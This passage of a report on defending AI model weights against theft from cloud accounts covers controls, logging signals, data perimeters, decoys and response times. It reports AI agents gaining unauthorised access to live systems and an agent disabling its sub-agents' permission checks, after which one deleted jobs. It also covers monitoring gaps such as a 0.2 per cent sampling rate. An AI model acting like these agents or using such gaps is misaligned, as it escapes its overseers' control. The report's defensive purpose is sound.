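| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Sending weights quickly from Anthropic's machines to the internet | Copies made inside the provider's storage service |
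| Two people must approve access to weights | Theft by one employee, or with one employee's stolen identity | Theft with a server's identity, if the rule covers only people |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Copying weights to unapproved storage | Shared snapshots, if the rule covers only buckets |
| Privileged cloud users must sign in again every hour | Long use of a stolen session | Any theft that needs less than an hour of access |
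| Privileged operations refused from unapproved networks | Use of a stolen administrator's credential elsewhere | Ordinary file reads, if they don't count as privileged |

Requiring users to sign in again every hour may do little against snapshot sharing or replication, because a thief needs the stolen session only long enough to set them up.

The other five controls are hardware security keys for signing in, checks on which devices may connect, a list of approved programs, network segmentation, and central monitoring with anomaly detection. The first three should make credentials harder to steal or use. Central monitoring could cover all four paths out of a cloud account, but only if it collects the relevant logs.

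Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31, 2026, after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company reduced standing access to systems that hold weights, expanded monitoring, and began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

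Reducing standing access lets fewer people reach the weights at any moment, so a stolen employee identity is less likely to give an attacker access. Blocking outgoing traffic should stop a hijacked server from uploading weights to an unknown address. But if the servers load models from a cloud provider's object store, Anthropic has to allow connections to that store, so it also needs a rule against writing to outside buckets.

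Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of January 2027 to have complete, central records of all its critical AI development activities, with AI searching them for threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI models. It wants to have made "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The first goal suggests that Anthropic's central records were still incomplete in October 2026.

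A third project concerns isolated systems like those at RAND's SL4. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, with less attention to physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic calls such roadmap goals "not hard commitments" and warns that it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

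These documents cover only one developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have stronger or weaker controls, and Anthropic's statements are no guide to which.

### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its safety work, but the reviews published so far mostly cover subjects other than weight storage. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. This kind of review can find weak reasoning, but it can't establish whether copying a file sets off an alarm.

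According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. This test is stronger evidence than a document review, but the system monitors what AI models do for employees and doesn't cover requests to cloud storage.

It could still matter for weights, because an AI agent with an employee's permissions could copy files as a person could. Anthropic checks only a sample of some kinds of internal AI traffic. One large category has a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent. If the system picked requests at random and an agent made 100 of them, the chance that it would check at least one is:

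1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The system would then also have to recognise that request as suspicious. Anthropic checks other categories far more often. For example, it checks a quarter of the important actions its common coding agents take.

One incident in the August report shows the effect of missing records. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that had copied files instead might have gone unnoticed, at least by this system. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on, but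 its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic removed the caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls from the public version of the August report, and readers can't tell which six. This is reasonable because a list of gaps would help a thief. But it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a control that covers every copy of the weights from one that covers only some.

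A defender against the four paths described earlier would want to know who controls the encryption keys at each cloud partner, whether Anthropic logs every read of a file that holds weights, and whether an ordinary administrator can share a snapshot with an outside account. Neither the ten controls, as ai.rud.is lists them, nor Anthropic's public roadmap covers these points. The company may have dealt with all of them privately.

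In the August report, Anthropic discloses that it doesn't expect to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of unknown software flaws. It says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently protect weights from such attackers. It also expects the problem to grow, partly because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways to exploit its models, such as training a rival model on their answers.

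### Leaks and a stolen key

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model, reported in January 2024. These cases are evidence that weights can leak, but not that anyone stole them from a cloud account by any of the four paths.

In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. This let them use a model without having its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic reported that nobody took weights or customer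 data.

As at Capital One, the company learned of the problem from an outside tip. It then contained the access within 90 minutes, which was possible because every request still went to Anthropic's models on machines Anthropic could control. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them running the model.

Someone can also use an API key to collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, which RAND includes among its 38 attack vectors. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful attack of this kind as involving roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. Only the servers already running the model need to read the weight files, so storage logs would show nothing unusual. A developer has to look for the attack in the records of requests to the model.

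### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

Most of the controls above are meant to stop people outside the cloud company. The company's own staff are a separate risk because they run the buildings and machines that hold the weights. Habryka and two Anthropic employees have argued publicly over whether Anthropic's security promises covered this risk.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, took effect in May 2025. It promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The promise excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required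 protections in place in time. A security gap could therefore have had serious consequences for the company.

Habryka argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all host Claude, have a motive to learn from a competitor's model. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to a machine running Claude and have the access records altered. With enough time at the machine, a competent team could then extract the weights from memory. If he is right, Anthropic was not protected against some of the espionage teams that its policy covered.

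He didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. These are guesses, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because the policy promised protection against a class of attacker whether or not anyone in that class wanted to attack.

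Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud deployments and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because it involved sophisticated insiders. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, including people at a partner company. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and he worried more about terrorists getting the weights than about large American companies getting them.

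The policy partly supports both readings of "insider". It lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, which suggests that the term means Anthropic's own staff. But it defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, and some data centre staff have that access.

Karnofsky later explained that he meant people with authorised access to the weights, and thought that most of them worked at Anthropic. On that reading, a data centre manager without authorisation is still an attacker Anthropic promised to resist. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident. Extending the exclusion to everyone who can reach the machines would avoid this problem, but Habryka estimates that it would then apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people, far more than the 50 to 100 he and other readers had expected.

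On whether they could do so, another participant in the discussion pointed to AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its virtual machines. AWS designed it so that none of its staff, whatever their rank, can access customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, examined the design and found "no gaps" that would compromise AWS's claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, and took this as a sign that existing ones didn't yet meet that standard.

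NCC Group's finding is good evidence against the claim that an AWS executive could log in and copy the weights. It is weaker evidence against theft by a team that can take a machine apart, and it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft. Habryka relied on general experience with hardware and conversations with experts, not on a demonstrated attack against machines running Claude. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic doesn't disclose its arrangements with each host.

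At SL3 in RAND's framework, a developer's suppliers must match its security, so a weakness at a cloud host counts against the developer whether or not the host's staff are defined as "insiders".

Anthropic has since replaced the disputed policy, releasing version 3.0 on February 24 and version 3.2 on April 29 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only under certain conditions, so a breach of the old wording has less bearing on what the company must do today.

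A host's staff could still steal the weights, and the developer would find this hard to detect. If a technician copied the weights from a machine's memory, the cloud audit log might not record it, and the developer would have to rely on the host's cameras, door records and hardware alarms.

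## Telemetry that would detect theft of weights from a cloud tenancy

Theft through a developer's own cloud account leaves more evidence than theft by a host's technician, and the developer can read much of it. Six signals are worth monitoring, though none covers every path the weights could take out of the account. How well the signals work depends partly on how model weights differ from ordinary business data.

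### Few files and many copies

Unauthorised reads of a finished model's weights should be easier to spot than those of a company's sales records, which change all day and which hundreds of employees and programs may have good reasons to read. The weights don't change, and few programs need them. Mistral Large 4 would fill about 68 files, which only the servers that run it and a few research and backup programs would need to read. RAND also points out that the size of the files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

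The short list of legitimate readers makes theft easier to detect even when the object log is very large. If servers load the model 1,000 times a day in 8 MB pieces, they add about 131 million entries to the log each day. But if only three roles read the files, from two networks, those entries contain at most six legitimate combinations of role and network. A rule can alert on any other combination without statistical analysis.

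Model weights are loaded constantly for legitimate use, so a thief's download blends in and the number of bytes read is weak evidence of theft. Models also have to stay online for customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate them, according to RAND.

Each region or partner cloud that runs the model may also need its own copy, with its own monitoring. Suppose a developer has 30 copies, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of correct logging. The chance that all 30 have it is:

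0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent.

### Six signals

| Signal | Thefts it can catch | Thefts it misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside account gains access to storage, snapshots, images or keys | Shared snapshots and images, opened buckets, replication to an outside account | Downloads and copies with a stolen identity, platform exports | Partners or new company accounts missing from the approved list |
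| Key use without a matching model load | Outside copies of encrypted snapshots, reads by new identities | Files under keys that S3 manages, weights already loaded on a hijacked server | Restarts, tests and backups |
| Reads by unexpected identities or from unexpected networks | Direct downloads, signed links, server-side copies requested from elsewhere | Shared snapshots, reads through an approved server | New servers, repairs, security scans |
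| Requests that a data perimeter refuses | Attempts on any path that the perimeter covers | Anything the perimeter allows | Wrong settings, new software |
| Use of a decoy file or credential | Searches, bulk copying, use of a planted key | Theft of only the real files, shared snapshots | Backup jobs, security scans, curious staff |
| Logs from partners and platforms | Theft of a partner's copy, platform exports | Anything the partner doesn't record or share | Partner maintenance unknown to the developer |

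### Permission changes and key use

Alerts for access granted to outside accounts should cover keys and roles as well as storage. The AWS events that MITRE lists for this kind of theft don't include changes to key permissions. But the recipient of a shared, encrypted snapshot also needs permission to use its key, so a company that monitors both snapshot sharing and key permissions has two chances to notice. A thief could also leave the storage settings alone and change a role that can already read the weights so that an outside account can assume it. CloudTrail records this change as UpdateAssumeRolePolicy.

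Alerts on permissions to use encryption keys need a filter, because routine operations create these permissions constantly. AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two* shows that when a user creates an encrypted disk, EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, creates a "grant" that lets EC2 use the key. An alert limited to grants to outside accounts should seldom fire, and staff can prevent most of the remaining false alarms by adding a partner to the approved list before they share anything.

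To check key use, a developer needs a list of expected model loads. The software that starts model servers can create this list by recording the machine, model and time of each start. According to the same AWS guide, the log entry for decrypting a virtual disk contains the identifier of the machine that mounted it. A decryption for a machine that the software never started would be strong evidence of misuse.

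The list also has to include unplanned loads. If 1 per cent of 1,000 daily loads are restarts after a crash, a list of only planned starts will cause ten false alarms a day. An intruder who controls the deployment software could add false entries to the list, so the developer should restrict who can change that software.

Matching is harder for files in S3 if the developer uses S3 Bucket Keys, which let S3 reuse key material. AWS states that S3 still fetches a key at least once for each requester and treats different roles as different requesters, so an unfamiliar role should appear in the log. But a thief who steals a model server's credential uses a familiar role and may add no entry.

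A developer could turn Bucket Keys off for the few buckets that hold weights and pay for the extra key requests. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this would also let the rules for an encryption key refer to individual files in a bucket, rather than only to the bucket as a whole.

Key use is a weaker signal on Google Cloud and Azure. Their storage services normally use a customer's key under the service's own identity, so the key log doesn't show who read the file.

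### Unexpected readers and refused requests

To find unexpected readers, a developer needs object logs, which are off by default. AWS explains that CloudTrail's object logs include the chain of roles through which the requester gained access. If model servers always get their role directly from EC2, a read by someone who reached that role through an automated build job is suspicious, even though the role is on the approved list. The log entries don't include the number of bytes sent, so the alert has to depend on the reader and the network.

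Failed reads can also give a warning. If S3 refuses an outside account's request for a file, the bucket's owner still receives the full log entry, according to AWS's *Receiving CloudTrail log files from multiple accounts*.

A thief who takes over a model server can read the weights using the server's usual role and network. They might then use their own AWS credentials on that server to upload the files to their own bucket. The victim's object log would not record the upload, because both the credentials and the bucket belong to the thief. If the upload goes through the victim's private endpoint, the endpoint's policy can block it.

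AWS can record these refusals as network activity events. It made the events generally available in February 2025 for five services, including S3 and the key service (AWS, 2025). *Logging network activity events* lists dozens more services and notes that the events can help reveal when someone uses outside credentials at an endpoint. Customers who turn the events on can choose to record only refusals.

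Google Cloud's equivalent needs less preparation because customers can't turn off the log of refused requests, according to *VPC Service Controls audit logging*. Each entry gives the caller, the source address, the target and the reason for the refusal. An administrator can still stop Google from storing these entries in the default log, so that change should trigger an alert too. On Azure, customers have to turn on the perimeter's access logs, according to Microsoft.

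Faulty settings and new software also cause refusals, many of which a trial period can reveal in advance. Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters* describes a mode that logs the requests a new rule would refuse but still lets them through.

### Decoys

Legitimate programs have no reason to use a decoy, so even one use is worth investigating. A developer might put a fake weight file beside the real ones, or leave an access key that grants no access where an intruder is likely to look. Google Cloud also suggests "honeypot perimeters" to identify attempts to probe its services. To detect reads of a decoy file, the developer must turn on object logging, but can limit it to that file.

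A decoy may not set off an alert until late in a theft. Suppose a thief downloads a folder of 68 real files and *k* decoys one at a time, in random order. The average position of the first decoy is:

(68 + *k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1).

The thief reaches a single decoy at the 35th file on average, about halfway through, and the first of four decoys at about the 15th, a fifth of the way through. A decoy file on a disk doesn't help if the thief shares a snapshot of the whole disk, because nobody opens the file in the victim's account.

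### What partners can supply

If a partner keeps weights in its own account, the developer can't see most of the signals there unless the partner sends them. The developer should ask for a continuous feed of permission changes, file reads and refused requests. Logs that arrive weeks later, after a written request, can only help reconstruct a theft.

A partner on AWS could instead decrypt its copy of the weights with a key in the developer's account. AWS logs the use of such a key in both accounts, so the developer would have its own record without asking the partner for one. The developer could also withdraw the key in an emergency. The partner might object, since a mistake by the developer could stop the partner's service.

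Platform logs matter when data goes straight from one online service to another. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how UNC3944 sent data from victims' Snowflake databases directly to S3 buckets that the group controlled. The victim's own cloud account would have no record of the export.

### Data perimeters on the three large clouds

A developer can turn the list of legitimate readers into rules that the provider enforces. On AWS, service control policies limit what the developer's identities can do, resource control policies limit who can use its resources, and endpoint policies limit requests through a private endpoint. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* uses these policies to meet six objectives. The last column of the table gives an example of a theft that meeting each objective should block.

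| Objective | Type of rule | Theft it should block |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted identities can use the company's resources | Resource control policy | An outside account reads a bucket that a thief has opened |
| Only trusted identities can send requests from the company's network | Endpoint policy | A thief uses their own credentials on a hijacked server |
| The company's identities can use only trusted resources | Service control policy | A stolen identity copies weights to an outside bucket |
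| Requests from the company's network can reach only trusted resources | Endpoint policy | A hijacked server uploads weights to an outside bucket |
| The company's identities can work only from expected networks | Service control policy | A thief uses a stolen credential at home |
| Requests for the company's resources can come only from expected networks | Resource control policy | A thief uses a signed link at home |

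Not every AWS service supports resource control policies, so a company has to attach some rules to individual resources. Perimeters also need exceptions for partners and for AWS's own services. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* gives the examples of Service Catalog and Data Exchange, which write to buckets the customer doesn't own. A separate account for weights should need fewer exceptions than one that also runs the rest of the business.

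With Google's VPC Service Controls, a copy between two buckets fails if only one is inside the customer's boundary. By default, Google also refuses requests from the internet, even if the credential is valid or someone has accidentally made the bucket public. But Google warns that the boundary doesn't block third-party services on the internet. If a hijacked server can reach an outside file-storage site, the developer needs a firewall at its own gateway to stop the upload.

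Azure's version is the network security perimeter. In its default "Transition" mode, storage falls back on its older firewall settings when no perimeter rule allows a connection. Microsoft warns that thieves may exploit storage left in this mode and urges customers to switch to "Enforced" mode, which blocks public traffic unless a rule allows it.

Even Enforced mode doesn't apply to traffic through private endpoints, so an alert for outside access on Azure should also fire when someone approves a new private endpoint. The perimeter doesn't work with Azure Backup or with replication between storage accounts. A thief therefore can't use replication to copy weights from storage inside the perimeter, but a developer that needs either feature has to leave that storage outside it.

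### Key policies and verified hardware

In S3, an encryption key's policy can allow the model servers' role to decrypt files while denying decryption to an administrator who can read the bucket. On Google Cloud and Azure, the developer can cut off the storage service's use of a key, but this stops every reader at once. To use keys to block only some readers there, the developer has to encrypt the files before uploading them.

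Encrypting the weights first also lets a developer release the key only to verified hardware. When a server starts, the hardware measures the software it is running and signs the result. The server sends the signed result to the key service, which checks it against the developer's rules. If the software matches, the service returns the key in a form that only that server can read. AWS, Google and Microsoft offer versions of this.

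A stolen credential is then much less useful, because using it on another computer doesn't unlock the files. The protection also covers snapshots if the server never writes the decrypted weights to disk.

Verified hardware also makes theft easier to detect, because almost any request for the key from an unapproved machine would be suspicious. AWS logs some refused key requests in the caller's account, which would be the developer's own account if the thief used one of the developer's identities. Software updates would cause most of the false alarms, because each update changes the measurement and the developer has to approve the new version before machines running it can get the key.

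An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software after the server has started can still reach the decrypted weights. An administrator could also weaken the rules for releasing the key, so the developer should set an alert for changes to those rules and require a second person to approve them. The AI chips also need to be verified, because the server has to send them the decrypted weights. The dispute over hosts' staff is partly about whether such hardware can withstand someone who takes it apart.

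### Stopping a copy of 1.05 TB

An alert can stop a theft only if the developer can act before the copy finishes. For a 1.05 TB model, the copying times at two speeds are:

1,050 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 105 seconds

1,050 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 1,050 seconds, or 17.5 minutes.

These speeds are in gigabytes per second, so even the slower one needs an eight-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief might reach the faster speed by renting one or more powerful machines from the same provider.

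The next table shows how much a thief would have by the time the developer blocked further reads, assuming the first read set off the alert.

| Time from first read to block | What could cause that delay | Taken at 1 GB per second | Taken at 10 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A live feed with an automatic block (an assumed time) | 30 GB (3%) | 300 GB (29%) |
| 2.5 minutes | Cox's average for log delivery, with an automatic block | 150 GB (14%) | Everything |
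| 5 minutes | The interval that AWS gives for file-read events, with an automatic block | 300 GB (29%) | Everything |
| 15 minutes | The same interval, then ten minutes for a person to respond | 900 GB (86%) | Everything |
| A few hours | S3 server access logs | Everything | Everything |

At 1 GB per second, an automatic response to the ordinary audit log would stop most of the copy, and a person who responded within ten minutes might stop the last part. At 10 GB per second, the copy would finish before the theft appeared in the same log. With a total delay of five minutes, the alert arrives before the copy finishes only if the copying speed is below 3.5 GB per second.

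An incomplete set of files normally won't run as is. But the thief may come back for the rest, so blocking one credential isn't enough if they have another. A smaller version of the model also leaves less time to respond. At 1 GB per second, the 233 GB version of Mistral Large 4 takes just under four minutes to copy, so the five-minute response would be too late.

A developer that turns on object logging can get a faster feed through AWS's EventBridge service. AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations* describes the feed as "near real-time" but gives no figure in seconds, so the developer should measure the delay with a harmless read. In accounts with little activity, log entries tend to wait the full five minutes. Cox suggests sending a harmless request every 30 seconds to see if delivery speeds up, but he hasn't tested the idea.

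If an automatic block disables the key or the servers' role after a false alarm, the servers can't load the model and customers may lose service. The developer can reduce this risk by reserving automatic blocking for signals with few innocent causes, such as access to a decoy or a read from an unknown network, and by blocking only the suspicious identity or address where possible.

Some alerts give the developer more time to respond. An alert that a snapshot has been shared can arrive well before the outside account finishes copying it, and a decoy credential might reveal an intruder days before they find the real one.

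### Prevention or detection first

One argument for putting prevention first is that a developer can't recall stolen weights. A rule that blocks copying works however fast the copy would run, and nobody has to read a log. Google Cloud argues in its threat report that its perimeter can stop data theft even after an intruder has begun running code on a company's cloud application. Google sells the perimeter, but the claim is consistent with how the perimeter handles copies to other Google storage.

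Data perimeters have gaps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates Google's perimeter as only partial protection against theft over web services, because data can still go to third parties. Mooney notes in *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* that applying rules at several levels adds protection but makes gaps hard to find. Datadog also found in its surveys that very few organisations had rules across all their accounts. A developer that relies on a perimeter without monitoring it may not learn about a gap until someone uses it.

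Those who would prioritize detection can argue that intruders often need much longer to prepare than to copy. The LastPass intruder was active around the company's cloud storage for 75 days, and Google Cloud describes a China-linked group that collected source code for at least 18 months. Defenders who were monitoring had many chances to detect these intruders, even if the intruders used methods that no detection rule covered. Detection also helps after a theft, because a developer that knows its weights were stolen can warn others and fix the weakness before the next model.

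But the same cases are also evidence against relying on detection, because the intruders went unnoticed for so long. The copying itself isn't known to have triggered an alert in any of the five cloud thefts examined earlier. Detection also depends on staff who can tell real alerts from false ones.

The case for putting prevention first is stronger for weights, because the list of permitted readers is short enough to enforce and a fast copy can finish before any log arrives. Prevention also improves detection, because once a perimeter blocks everything outside the list, the monitoring team can concentrate on refused requests and attempts to change the rules, which are much rarer than reads.

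Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic helps in a similar way. At 100 MB per second, copying 1.05 TB takes almost three hours, so a response after 15 minutes would stop the copy at about 9 per cent. The limit has to apply to routes out of the network where the servers run rather than to storage as a whole, because loading the weights 1,000 times a day requires an average of about 12 GB per second from storage.

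The two kinds of control can also conflict. Microsoft warns that Azure automatically disables the analytic rules in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, if a customer puts a network security perimeter around the log store Sentinel uses. A developer that added the perimeter to protect its logs would therefore stop getting alerts from those rules.

### A compromised provider

All the audit, key-use and refusal logs described here come from the provider's systems. An intruder who controlled those systems, or an employee with enough access, might copy weights without creating a log entry or delete the entry before the log is delivered. CloudTrail's signatures can reveal later changes to a log file, but they don't prove that AWS recorded every request.

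Customers cannot use their own logs to rule out that a compromised provider copied the weights. A key store outside the provider gives the customer an independent record of requests for the key, and a request missing from the provider's log would be a reason to investigate. But once the provider has decrypted the weights, it can copy them from its memory without requesting the key again.

Encrypting the weights before upload protects them from someone who controls only the provider's storage. Verified hardware extends this protection to running servers, but the developer has to trust whoever signs the statements about the hardware. AWS signs them for its own Nitro System. At other providers, the chip maker signs them for some servers, so the check depends less on the cloud company.
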